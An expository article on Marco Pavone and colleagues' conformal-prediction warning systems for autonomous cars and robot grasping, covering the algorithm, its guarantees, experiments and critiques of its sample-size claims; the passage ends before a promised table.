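# Marco Pavone's work on conformal prediction for robot safety guarantees

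## Missed warnings and the idea of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any model's scores into predictions with a guaranteed error rate by ranking each new case among past cases. Since 2021 the roboticist Marco Pavone and his co-authors have used it to build alarms for cars and robots. These alarms provably miss few dangerous situations, even when engineers have only a few dozen examples of danger.

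According to NVIDIA's page *Marco Pavone*, Pavone is the company's vice president in charge of research on autonomous systems and physical AI, and a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University, where he heads the Autonomous Systems Laboratory. He is the last author of the central paper on these alarms. He and Silvio Savarese supervised the doctoral thesis of the paper's first author, Rachel Luo, *Sample-efficient uncertainty calibration for reliable autonomous systems* (2023). The third part of the thesis covers the warning system.

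The central paper, *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), has seven authors. It first appeared online on 28 September 2021 and was last revised on 2 January 2024. Luo presented it in June 2022 at the Workshop on the Algorithmic Foundations of Robotics. The *International Journal of Robotics Research* then invited an extended version for a special issue of the workshop's best papers, according to Luo's curriculum vitae. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) kept the title for the extended version and added experiments on whether missed warnings come in clusters and how a poor safety score affects the number of false alarms.

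### Thirty examples and a 5% target

Luo and colleagues show that 30 examples of dangerous situations are enough to tune a warning system so that it provably misses at most 5% of dangers. This guarantee is different from high confidence that a particular system's true miss rate is below 5%, which would take more than 30 examples to establish. A system that misses one danger in twenty would still catch 30 independent dangers in a row with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so a perfect record on 30 cases is weak evidence that the true miss rate is under 5%.

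Pavone and his colleagues turn to data because the alternatives are poor. Driving software now contains neural networks that predict where other road users will go, and the laws of motion can't be used to predict whether the driver ahead will brake. A grasping robot relies on a similar network to judge whether its grip will hold. Proving safety from first principles would require an accurate model of all this, which nobody has. Luo and colleagues find problems with each of the older methods of fault detection. Duplicate hardware requires extra components, signal processing works well only for processes in a steady state, and plausibility checks miss any fault that leaves the system in a physically possible condition. Engineers also commonly train a classifier to label situations as unsafe and adjust its threshold until it misses few of the test examples, but this gives no guarantee about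 the next situation.

A guarantee from data needs examples of actual failures, such as a dropped object or two cars coming too close, and these are hard to collect. Nobody wants to stage thousands of near-collisions, and a fleet that drives well will produce them slowly.

A warning system can go wrong in two ways. Its false negative rate is the share of unsafe situations in which it gives no warning. Its false positive rate is the share of safe situations in which it gives one. In symbols:

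$$\text{FNR} = \Pr[\text{no warning} \mid \text{unsafe}], \qquad \text{FPR} = \Pr[\text{warning} \mid \text{safe}].$$

The two rates have different denominators. If 20 of 1,000 driving situations are unsafe, a system that misses one danger and raises 49 needless alarms has a false negative rate of 1 in 20, or 5%, and a false positive rate of 49 in 980, also 5%.

A target for the false negative rate is trivial to meet on its own. A system that always warns has a false negative rate of zero, so it meets any target, but it raises 980 false alarms in the example. A system that ignores the road and warns at random 95% of the time misses 5% of dangers, which meets a 5% target, but it also disturbs the driver in 95% of safe situations. Luo and colleagues treat a missed danger as the more serious error, since a needless warning may be only an inconvenience. They therefore prove that the false negative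 rate meets the target, then try to make the false positive rate as low as they can.

### Ranking a new case among old ones

Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out conformal prediction at length in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The most widely used form leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a short calibration step. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes it roughly as follows.

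1. Choose a score: a number that says how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction. For a model that predicts a distance, the size of the error will do.
2. Take calibration data, which are past cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training, and compute the score of each.
3. Choose an error rate ε and set a threshold near the top of the sorted scores. With n calibration cases, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), counted from the smallest and rounded up.
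4. For a new case, list every outcome whose score would not exceed the threshold. This list, or region, is the prediction.

The true outcome then lies in the region with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the new case is equally likely.

The more familiar assumption in statistics is that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case comes separately from the same source. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence of such cases is the product of their individual probabilities, which is the same in any order. But exchangeable data need not be independent. In a shuffled pack of cards, every order is equally likely, yet an ace on top makes it less likely that the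 next card is an ace.

A small example shows why it is enough. Suppose a model predicts how far away the car in front will be in three seconds, and on nine past occasions it was wrong by 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.1 metres. A tenth occasion comes. Its error can fall into any of ten slots: below 0.2, in one of the eight gaps, or above 3.1. Ten different errors can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all equally likely if the cases are exchangeable. The largest of the ten arrives last in 9! = 362,880 of them, which is exactly one order in ten. The same count holds for the second largest, the smallest and every rank between, so the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. (If scores can tie, a random draw decides the order.)

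So the new error has a one in ten chance of exceeding all nine old ones. If the model now predicts 20 metres, the region from 16.9 to 23.1 metres has a 90% chance of containing the true distance. If the engineer sets the threshold at 2.0 metres instead of 3.1, the region is narrower and the chance drops to 80%. With only nine scores, guaranteeing an error rate below 10% requires a region that contains every distance. To guarantee a 5% error rate with a bounded region, the engineer needs at least nineteen scores.

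The one-in-ten figure is an average over possible draws of both the nine past calibration cases and the new case, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates call the guarantee marginal. If those nine cases happened to be unusually easy, 3.1 metres is too small a margin, and later errors will exceed it more than one time in ten.

They also address the suspicion that a guarantee that holds even for an arbitrarily bad model is too good to be true. The guarantee does hold, but a bad model makes the prediction regions less useful. When the score ranks easy and hard cases correctly, the regions are small for easy cases and large for hard ones. If the score is random noise, the region is a random selection of outcomes, large enough to contain the truth as often as required but useless in practice.

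### Object poses with error bounds

*Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) applies the standard form of conformal prediction to a routine problem in robot vision, estimating an object's pose (its position and orientation in space) from one photograph. The usual software works in two stages. A neural network first locates the object's keypoints, a handful of fixed points on it, in the image. A geometric solver then looks for the pose that would put those points where the network found them. The network is sometimes wildly wrong about a keypoint, and the usual fast solvers can fail without any sign of it.

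For each keypoint, the network produces a heatmap that assigns every pixel a probability of being the keypoint's location. Yang and Pavone multiply the distance from the true keypoint to the heatmap's peak by the probability at the peak, so the score is high when the network is confidently wrong. An image's score is the highest among its keypoints, so a single threshold covers all of them. In a new image, each keypoint gets a circle around its peak with a radius equal to the threshold divided by the peak probability, so a lower peak probability gives a wider circle. A second version of the score gives ellipses instead. At ε = 0.1, all the true keypoints lie inside their circles with probability at least 90%.

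The authors collect into one set every pose that projects all the keypoints into their circles. The true pose belongs to this set exactly when the true keypoints lie in the circles, so the 90% guarantee carries over unchanged. To get a single estimate, their program samples poses from the set and averages them. It then bounds the largest rotation and the largest shift between the average and any pose in the set. The exact maximum is hard to compute, so the program solves an easier, relaxed problem whose answer is never below the true maximum; this takes about eight seconds. Whenever the set contains the true pose, the error of the estimate cannot exceed the bound.

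Yang and Pavone tested the method on LineMOD Occlusion, a collection of 1,214 images of eight objects on a table. They calibrated on 200 of these images and tested on all 1,214. For all eight objects, the set contained the true pose in about 90% of images at ε = 0.1 and about 60% at ε = 0.4, mostly within five percentage points. Including the calibration images in the test makes the match look slightly better, because the threshold itself fixes the share near 90% on those images at ε = 0.1. But they are only a sixth of the total, so they cannot account for the result.

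The exchangeability assumption had some support here. Frames from a single video resemble their neighbours and would violate the assumption, but the dataset's creators divided the hemisphere of possible viewpoints into equal pieces and took at most one image from each. The 200 calibration images must also be a fair sample of the rest, which the spacing of the viewpoints does not by itself ensure.

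The accuracy results are more mixed. Yang and Pavone counted an estimate as a success if its keypoints were, on average, within five pixels of their true positions. When given the true box around each object, the program succeeded in 67% to 71% of cases, compared with 61% for PVNet, the best of the earlier methods they compared. With boxes from an automatic detector, a closer match to a working robot's conditions, it succeeded in 57% to 62% of cases, about the same as PVNet.

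A guarantee can hold even when the estimate is poor. For one object, an egg box, the set of poses contained the true one about as often as for the other objects, yet the averaged estimate succeeded in fewer than 0.2% of cases. Some of the error bounds were also uninformative. Where the circles were large, the bound on rotation reached 180 degrees, which excludes no orientation. The authors list this looseness as a limitation and attribute it to the choice of score and the size of the regions.

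### A guarantee for the dangerous cases alone

The standard form has a worse defect for a warning system, because its error rate averages over all cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 driving situations with 20 dangers, a system that always predicts "safe" misses every danger but is wrong in only 2% of situations, so it meets a 5% error target.

Luo and colleagues therefore build on a variant called Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and others introduced in 2003. It puts each case into exactly one category and calibrates each category separately, so the guarantee holds within every category. The dangerous cases are still exchangeable, because if all orders of the whole collection are equally likely, so are all orders of the dangerous cases inside it. A new dangerous case is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the past dangerous cases. Using the alarm does not require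 knowing whether the new situation is dangerous. The guarantee is that if the situation turns out to be unsafe, the chance that the alarm gave no warning is at most ε.

A new danger can rank in any of 31 positions relative to 30 past dangers. An alarm that stays silent only when a new situation looks safer than all 30 will miss a danger with probability 1/31, or about 3.2%, which is within the 5% target. Adding safe examples does not change this probability. They matter for the false positive rate, which the Mondrian guarantee for unsafe cases does not limit.

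## A warning system for driving and robotic grasping

An alarm needs a score to rank a new danger among old ones. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* derives this score from a model that many robots already run to predict what will happen next. Y is the model's prediction, and Z is the true future, meaning what would happen without a warning. In a car, both could be the paths of the surrounding vehicles over the next few seconds. A true safety score f(Z) measures how safe the true future is, for instance by the distance to the nearest car. A situation is unsafe if f(Z) is below a threshold f₀, which the engineer chooses.

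Z is not yet known when the alarm has to sound or stay off, so the alarm uses a surrogate safety score g(Y), computed from the prediction Y. If Y and Z are the same kind of thing, g can be f applied to the predicted future. Otherwise the engineer has to design g. For a robot that stacks boxes, g could be a classifier's estimate of the chance that the stack will stand.

If the model were perfect, the engineer could warn whenever g(Y) is below f₀ and miss no unsafe situations. But real models make errors. Suppose any distance under 10 metres is unsafe, and the model has sometimes predicted 14 metres when the true distance was 8. An alarm set at 10 metres would miss those cases, so Luo and colleagues set the cut-off from the scores the model gave to past unsafe situations.

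### The algorithm

The algorithm needs a set of past situations, each with its prediction and true outcome. It processes a new prediction Ŷ in four steps.

1. It keeps only the past situations that turned out unsafe and lists their surrogate scores. Call the number of these scores M.
2. If the new score g(Ŷ) ties with scores on the list, it draws a whole number U at random between 0 and the number of ties. Without ties, U is 0.
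3. It counts the N listed scores that are strictly below the new one and computes q = (N + U + 1)/(M + 1).
4. It warns if q ≤ 1 − ε, and otherwise gives no warning.

The quantity N + U + 1 is the new situation's rank among all M + 1 scores, counted from the most dangerous-looking. The alarm therefore stays silent only when the new situation looks safer than nearly all the past dangerous ones.

### Why it misses few dangers

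Proposition 1 states that the algorithm misses an unsafe situation with probability at most ε + 1/(M + 1). The proof applies the counting argument for conformal prediction to the unsafe cases.

Suppose the new situation is in fact unsafe. By that argument, its rank is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to M + 1. The alarm is silent when the rank exceeds (1 − ε)(M + 1). The number of ranks above that line is ε(M + 1), rounded up to a whole number, which is less than ε(M + 1) + 1. Each rank has probability 1/(M + 1), so

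$$\Pr[\text{no warning} \mid \text{unsafe}] = \frac{\lceil \varepsilon (M+1) \rceil}{M+1} < \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

This holds for every collection of M + 1 scores, and therefore on average over collections. The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy or the meaning of g.

The extra 1/(M + 1), called the discretization error, comes from rounding. An engineer who wants a false negative rate of at most ε* therefore runs the algorithm with ε = ε* − 1/(M + 1). The results for a 5% target are as follows.

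| Unsafe examples | The alarm is silent when the new score exceeds | Chance of missing a danger |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | (never silent) | 0 |
| 20 | all 20 | 1/21, or 4.8% |
| 30 | all 30 | 1/31, or 3.2% |
| 39 | all 39 | 1/40, or 2.5% |
| 40 | at least 39 of the 40 | 2/41, or 4.9% |

With 19 examples, the rounding term is 1/20, which uses up the whole 5%. That leaves ε = 0, and since q is never above 1, the system always warns. From 20 to 39 examples, it stays silent only if the new score is higher than the score of every past dangerous example, a rule that relaxes with the fortieth example. Within this range, more data makes the system more cautious, because the highest of 39 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 20.

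Luo and colleagues recommend about 1.5/ε* − 1 unsafe examples, which is 29 for a target ε* of 5%. Both the workshop and extended versions state that about 30 unsafe examples are enough for a 5% "false positive rate". From context, this should be "false negative rate", since Proposition 1 does not limit false positives.

The bound is slightly wasteful at 19 examples. An alarm that stays silent only for scores above all 19 would miss exactly one danger in 20, which meets the 5% target. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) uses this tighter rule for cameras that detect fires. The two rules differ only when the target multiplied by M + 1 is a whole number, as it is here (0.05 × 20 = 1).

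### Too few examples

Proposition 2 shows that even a cleverer rule would raise many false alarms if it had only ten examples. The proposition covers rules that use only the order of the scores, including those that sometimes warn at random. If such a rule has T unsafe examples and guarantees a false negative rate of at most ε for any source of data, its false positive rate is at least 1 − (1 + T)ε.

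Suppose the rule uses the ranking with probability γ and otherwise always warns. Unless it also warns at every rank, there is at least one rank at which it does not warn. A new danger takes that rank with probability 1/(T + 1), so the rule misses at least a share γ/(T + 1) of dangers. Keeping this share within ε requires γ to be at most (T + 1)ε. The rule always warns the rest of the time, so at least 1 − (T + 1)ε of safe situations trigger a warning.

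With 10 examples and a 5% target, γ can be at most 0.55, and at least 45% of safe situations trigger a warning. The rate is that low only if the score separates safe from unsafe situations perfectly. The paper's algorithm does not mix in random warnings, so in this case it warns every time.

They prove the proposition for rules based on order and conjecture that it holds for all rules. Based on this, they call their algorithm asymptotically optimal. That is fair for the number of examples a rule needs, which is on the order of 1/ε. But for a 5% target, the bound reaches zero at 19 examples and gives no information about false alarms from there on, so it can't show that a warning system tuned on 30 examples raises as few false alarms as possible.

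Past that point, false alarms depend mostly on how far the scores of safe and unsafe situations overlap. If the scores do not overlap, an alarm with enough data can catch every danger without any false alarms. If both kinds of situation have the same distribution of scores, an alarm that misses 5% of dangers also goes off in 95% of safe situations. A better prediction model or a better choice of g can improve on this, but more calibration data cannot.

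### Tests on recorded driving

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* tests the alarm on two public driving datasets, using Trajectron++, a prediction model that Pavone and others published in 2020. The safety score is a distance that counts a car straight ahead as closer than one equally far to the side, and the difference grows with speed. The appendix to the 2022 version compares this distance to time to collision, a more familiar measure. Time to collision is infinite unless two vehicles are exactly on course to hit each other, while the paper's distance changes smoothly.

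The first collection, nuScenes, has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. The second, from the ride-hailing company Lyft, has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. Trajectories within a scene resemble one another, so the researchers drew one at random from each scene. They calibrated on scenes that Trajectron++ had not been trained on. For each setting, they averaged the results of 100 trials, each with a new random split of the pooled data.

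On nuScenes, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the false negative rate stayed within the bound of Proposition 1 in every setting tested, and within one or two percentage points of the target. The false positive rate was well below 1%. The Lyft data, with about 50 unsafe examples, gave similar results. The false negative rate also varied little between splits.

The false alarm figure for nuScenes is impressive, but "unsafe" had a loose meaning there. The calibration part of the collection has only 105 scenes, so with one trajectory from each, 50 to 70 unsafe examples make up half to two-thirds of the total. A condition that common means that another car was within a generous distance, not that there was a near-collision. The test part has 150 scenes, which would leave some 50 to 80 safe ones, so a rate below 1% means less than one false alarm per split on average. The Lyft test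 is closer to the problem that motivates the paper. Its calibration part has about 2,400 scenes, so roughly one situation in fifty was unsafe.

### Grasping, and a score made of noise

The second application is a robot arm that picks up objects in a warehouse. A neural network called GQ-CNN takes a three-dimensional scan of an object and a proposed grip, and estimates the probability that the robot will lift and carry the object successfully. The warning system uses that probability as g and treats a failed pick as unsafe. It tunes a threshold on g, as is commonly done with classifiers, but adds a guarantee.

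The data came from DexNet 4.0, a collection of simulated grasps. At ε = 0.05, the alarm missed 5% of failures and flagged 11% of the grasps that would have succeeded. At ε = 0.10, it missed 10% and flagged 4%. Whether 11% is tolerable depends on how often the robot fails. If one grasp in ten fails, then out of 1,000 grasps the alarm would catch 95 of the 100 failures and flag 99 good grasps, so about half of its warnings would be false.

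The test used about 500,000 pick attempts, half of them for calibration, according to the 2022 appendix. With so many examples, the rounding term is nearly zero, which explains why the false negative rates match the chosen ε so closely.

The extended version also tests the system with a deliberately worsened score, mixing the network's estimate with 25% and then 50% random noise before replacing it with noise altogether. The false negative rate stayed within the bound throughout, but false alarms increased with the amount of noise. With pure noise, the alarm went off in 90% to 95% of safe cases, about as often as the alarm that warns at random.

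A fairly good score can also produce many false alarms when the target is strict. Sandireddy calibrated two small fire detectors on half of a set of 4,306 test images and measured them on the other half, over 200 random splits. At a 5% target, 1.2% to 3.0% of images without fire or smoke set off an alarm. At a 1% target, the range was 6.7% to 21.9%. For some images of distant fires or thin smoke, the detector found nothing and gave a score of zero. No threshold can separate those images from ones without fire or smoke, and catching a few more of the hardest cases means accepting many more false alarms.

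### What shuffling the data hides

Luo and colleagues pooled their driving data and reshuffled them before every trial. Shuffling makes every order of the cases equally likely, so the data met Proposition 1's assumption of exchangeability. The false negative rate therefore had to stay within the bound on average, apart from chance variation and programming mistakes. These tests confirm that the theorem and the code work. No theorem determines the false positive rates in advance, so measuring them provided new information, and the results show that the alarms can be useful. But the tests give no evidence that situations a car encounters next year will be exchangeable with those in the calibration data.

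*Conformally Calibrated Adaptive Computation in Neural Operators* (2026), a paper by other researchers on neural networks for scientific computing, makes this caveat explicit. It pooled 824 examples and re-split them 2,000 times, and it warns that such results "do not show that the data are exchangeable".

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the calibration and test cases differ on purpose. It uses 49,787 nuScenes trajectories and a simple model that assumes each vehicle keeps its speed and heading. The error margin was meant to contain the true position 90% of the time, and it did when the data were split at random. Errors were also similar in Boston and Singapore, with 90% of predictions in each city off by less than about 24 metres. But a margin calibrated on vehicles driving straight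 covered only 66.9% of vehicles that were turning. These figures do not give the warning system's miss rate, because they measure the size of prediction errors and come from a much cruder model than Trajectron++. They do show that an error guarantee that holds under random splits can fail badly when driving behaviour changes, even within one dataset.

### Learning danger from a person who stops the robot

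The method needs recorded failures and a formula f that defines what counts as a failure. Neither is always available. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a monitor for two-armed robots using only successful runs. Its guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not missed failures.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) keep the bound on misses but use human feedback instead of a predefined safety function. They point out that the method of Luo and colleagues requires such a function, which is hard to write down for a surgical robot touching soft tissue, for example. In their method, a person watches the robot and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The robot's state at that moment, such as its position, tilt and velocity, is called an error state.

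The simplest version of Feldman and colleagues' alarm measures the distance from each of N known error states to the nearest other one. It sorts these distances and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as a radius. It then warns whenever the robot comes within that radius of any known error state. They prove that a new error state falls outside this warning region with probability at most ε. The proof holds even though the same few failures define the region and set its size, so none have to be held back for calibration. A refined version also uses the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

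The alarm checks the robot at every time step, and the guarantee covers the whole run. If the person would have stopped the run, its last state is an error state, and the alarm misses that state with probability at most ε. Earlier checks can only add warnings, so they don't increase the chance of a miss. But an alert at the last moment counts as a success, so the robot gets useful notice only if the person stops runs early.

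Feldman and colleagues first tried this on a simulated quadcopter whose controller had no information about the obstacles in the room. The quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights. They fitted the alarm to 25 unsafe flights, repeated this 20 times with new data, and tested each version on 500 flights. Crashes without an alert were as rare as the theory requires. In a second simulation, a neural network used camera images to steer the quadcopter through a gate. One author watched 200 flights and flagged 45. Over 20 random splits, each using 30 of the flagged flights and 100 safe ones, the average miss rate was below ε for all four ways of encoding the images. These splits all came from a single collection of flights, so the result has the same limitation as the driving tests.

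They then used the alarm to change the robot's behaviour. When the planned path entered the suspected region, a backup controller steered towards an earlier safe flight. In 50 simulated flights at ε = 0.1, this cut collisions from 52% to 14%. Forbidding the original controller to enter the region cut them only to 32%, because the crashes moved to the corners of obstacles, where the alarm had no examples.

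The guarantee on missed alerts does not cover the 14% crash rate. If every crash came from a missed alert, the rate would be about 0.1 × 52%, or 5%. Anything above that must come from chance or from the backup controller failing after an alert. In a larger comparison, with 500 flights for each value of ε, the crash rate roughly matched this calculation.

Finally, an author reviewed 100 simulated flights around a table, a lamp, a ladder and a gate, and flagged 52 as unsafe. Feldman and colleagues chose ε = 0.096 so that the same calculation gave a 5% failure rate, then flew a real quadcopter five times on each of six routes. It passed higher above the table and no longer tried to fly through the ladder. Thirty flights are enough to show these changes but far too few to check the 5% failure rate.

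## What a guarantee from 30 failures promises

With 30 examples of danger, the 1/31 chance of a miss is an average over both calibration sets and new dangers. A stronger guarantee would apply to the specific system the engineers built. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* argues that the weaker guarantee is often good enough and that the stronger one needs far more data. The weaker guarantee does suit some users, but the difference in data is much smaller than the paper's comparison suggests.

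### The authors' case

The stronger guarantee comes from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard framework for proving that a system trained on examples will work on new ones. It is a high-confidence guarantee, whereas the conformal one is marginal. It assumes i.i.d. data, and an alarm meets it if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, its false negative rate is below ε. With δ = 5%, the engineers can be 95% confident that the alarm they built has a false negative rate below ε.

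Luo and colleagues point out that robots rarely encounter i.i.d. data. Suppose the calibration data contain one short snippet from each of many drives, and the car then starts a new drive. Snippets from the new drive resemble one another, so they are not independent and the PAC guarantee does not apply. But each snippet, taken alone, is exchangeable with the calibration data, which is all the conformal guarantee requires. That guarantee limits the chance of a miss at each danger, but misses may still cluster.

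The guarantee also still holds if danger becomes more or less common. The algorithm uses only the unsafe examples, so engineers can seek out dangerous situations, as long as these are typical of dangers on the road. Luo and colleagues simulated this by deleting safe examples from the nuScenes data, and the alarm performed much as before.

Luo and colleagues concede that this guarantee may reassure a company with a large fleet less than it reassures a single driver. Most drivers never face more than one collision, so they have little reason to care whether one missed warning makes another more likely. Suppose a fleet meets 100 dangers, each with a 5% chance of a missed warning. If misses are independent, the company can expect about five, and the chance of 20 or more is below one in a million. If they are perfectly correlated, which the conformal guarantee also allows, there is a 5% chance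 that the alarm misses all 100. Luo and colleagues attribute this risk to correlated data rather than to their method, and suggest insurance as one way to reduce it.

They also compare sample sizes. Conformal prediction needs on the order of 1/ε unsafe examples, and they put the figure for PAC learning at 1/ε². Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, repeats this comparison. The PAC figure rests on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed average strays from the true one. If an alarm with a fixed threshold misses a share ε̂ of M unsafe examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

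$$\text{FNR} \le \hat{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

Even an alarm that misses none of the examples therefore needs M ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) examples to prove that its miss rate is at most ε. For a 5% target and 95% confidence, that is about 600.

Luo and colleagues also see an advantage in their guarantee always holding, whereas a PAC guarantee fails with probability δ. The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, including the unlucky ones.

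### The alarm an engineer ends up with

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) object that a designer usually has one calibration set and builds one system from it. The conformal bound holds on average over all the sets the designer might have drawn, so the error rate of that one system may exceed it.

Farid and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. A robot observes a number between −1 and 1 and fails if the sum of that number and unseen noise from the same range passes a threshold. They tuned conformal failure predictors to a 5% error target on many training sets. The average error met the target, but the error bars, one standard deviation wide, extended past it, and many individual predictors exceeded the target.

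An exact formula gives the probability of this for i.i.d. data with continuous scores. Let t be the score that 5% of all dangers exceed. An alarm tuned on 30 unsafe examples stays silent only above their highest score, so its true miss rate is above 5% exactly when all 30 scores are below t. Each score is below t with probability 0.95, so the chance is again 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. About one engineer in five who follows the recipe will therefore build an alarm that misses more than 5% of dangers, and about one in 24 will build one that misses more than 10%. The average miss rate across all such alarms is still 3.2%.

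More data does not always lower the chance that the true rate exceeds the 5% target. That chance falls to 14% with 39 examples, then jumps to 40% with the fortieth, when the algorithm relaxes its rule. It keeps falling and jumping as the number of examples grows. With 999 examples it is about 42%, although by then the true rate is seldom more than one percentage point over the target.

None of this is a problem for the driver in Luo and colleagues' example, who doesn't know whether the calibration set was lucky and so should put the chance of a miss at the next danger at 3.2%. It is a problem for the fleet operator, because every car shares the same threshold, though Luo and colleagues do not mention this. If the dangers are independent and an alarm tuned on 30 examples misses one, the chance that it misses the next is 2/32, or 6.25%, about twice the original figure. Misses can therefore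 cluster even when the situations on the road are unrelated.

### The price of high confidence

An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 5% can keep the threshold at the highest unsafe score and collect more unsafe examples. With n unsafe examples, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. The table gives the minimum number of unsafe examples for each kind of guarantee.

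| Guarantee | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, with the paper's algorithm | 20 | 100 |
| 95% confidence, exact calculation | 59 | 299 |
| 95% confidence, Hoeffding bound | 600 | 14,979 |

The exact requirement is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, so it grows in proportion to 1/ε, as the marginal requirement does. High confidence takes about three times as much data at either target. Most of the gap that Luo and colleagues report comes from their use of Hoeffding's bound, which doesn't account for the number of misses varying much less when misses are rare. They call the bound the tightest possible up to constants, which is fair for error rates near one half.

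Using 59 examples has another drawback, because a threshold at the highest score causes more false alarms as examples are added. An engineer who sets the threshold at the second-highest score needs 93 examples for the same confidence.

In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey for engineers of autonomous systems, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues describe the same repair in general form. They sort the calibration scores as usual, then choose a more cautious position in the list. One version of their correction uses Hoeffding's inequality. Another, which is sharper for small error rates, needs about 340 examples for a 5% target and 95% confidence, a number that also grows like 1/ε. They also mention a third version, based on the beta distribution. Farid and colleagues write that conformal prediction with high-probability guarantees is computationally intractable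 except in very simple settings, but an alarm with a single threshold only requires sorting the scores.

The formula behind these numbers goes back to a 2012 paper by Vovk. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, restate it. If N calibration scores are i.i.d. and the threshold leaves J of them above it, the chance that the true error rate exceeds E is at most

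$$\sum_{j=0}^{J} \binom{N}{j} E^{j} (1-E)^{N-j}.$$

With J = 0, N = 30 and E = 0.05, this is 0.95³⁰.

Coppola and Mazo mainly warn against a misuse of the formula. Suppose an engineer records only whether each test run crashed and uses those yes/no results as scores. Conformal prediction then returns a set of possible outcomes for the next run. Sometimes the set is "crash or no crash", which is always correct but useless. If the system crashes too often, only these uninformative predictions reach the promised accuracy, and the theorem holds because they occur often enough. The theorem does not estimate the crash probability. Coppola and Mazo find this mistake in three papers on the safety of control systems.

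To estimate the failure rate of a finished system, they recommend binomial confidence intervals, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid whatever the true rate. If an alarm with a fixed threshold catches 30 out of 30 new, independent dangers, the upper limit on its miss rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence. After 59 out of 59, the limit is just under 5%. So 59 dangers are enough both for setting a threshold from continuous scores and for testing one already set.

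### Learning the whole predictor

Farid and colleagues seek high confidence for something more ambitious than a threshold. They train a neural network to predict from camera images whether a robot will fail, and they bound its false alarms as well as its misses. Their tool is PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a predictor drawn at random from a trained distribution over network weights. The designer fixes one distribution, the prior, before seeing the N training environments, and fits a second, the posterior, to them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error in new environments is at most

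$$\text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL} + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where KL measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Training minimises the whole expression, so the network gains nothing by fitting the data closely if that takes it too far from the prior.

This formula bounds the total error. When failures are rare, a predictor can keep that error low by always predicting success, so Farid and colleagues derive a weighted version that bounds the false negative and false positive rates separately.

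They first tested the method on a small drone that steers around obstacles using depth images. When the network predicts a crash, the drone stops and lands. Stopping takes about half a second, so a useful warning has to come at least that long before the crash. They used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 to optimise the bound. With obstacles placed at random, the drone's controller crashed in 25% of simulated flights. The bound on the predictor's total error was 12.8%, and the measured error was 10.1%. In a harder setting with hidden obstacles, the controller crashed in 51% of flights, the bound was 15.4% and the measured error was 12.5%.

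In 15 real flights in each of two settings, the predictor raised one false alarm in the first setting and two in the second, and made no other errors. Across the two settings, it caught all eleven crashes that would have happened. This is encouraging but weak evidence about misses, because it is compatible with a miss rate of up to 24% at 95% confidence.

The second test used a robot arm that picks up mugs, with 5,000 simulated environments for the prior and 5,000 for the bound. Three versions of the arm's controller failed in roughly 12%, 22% and 48% of simulated attempts. The bounds on the predictor's total error were 8.7%, 13.0% and 14.2%, and its errors in simulation were lower, at 5.8%, 10.1% and 11.8%. With real mugs, the predictor made two, four and four errors in 30 attempts each, including two missed failures. Four errors in 30 is 13.3%, slightly above the 13.0% bound, but 30 attempts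 are too few to show a violation. Farid and colleagues mention chance and differences between simulated and real images as possible causes.

These bounds are close to the measured errors, which is rare for neural networks, but the method used thousands of failures where Luo and colleagues used dozens. The comparison is imperfect because a PAC-Bayes bound has to hold for every network that training might have produced, while a conformal alarm adjusts one number on top of an existing score. Thousands of failures are practical to collect in simulation, with controllers that fail often. Farid and colleagues note that their best controller succeeded only about 87.5% of the time, and that one with a 99.9% success rate might require very many samples.

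### Whether misses come together

The extended version of the central paper does not cite Farid and colleagues, but its experiment on clustering is relevant to their objection. Luo and colleagues found that the variance of the false negative rate across the 100 splits of the Lyft driving data was always below 0.003. They conclude that users need not worry much about correlated failures, provided the test situations are not highly correlated.

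These variances are in squared units, which makes the spread look smaller than it is, so the table converts them to standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows the spread that independent misses would produce, using a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates and assuming 50 unsafe cases for calibration and 50 for testing. It gives a range because ε may or may not include the rounding term.

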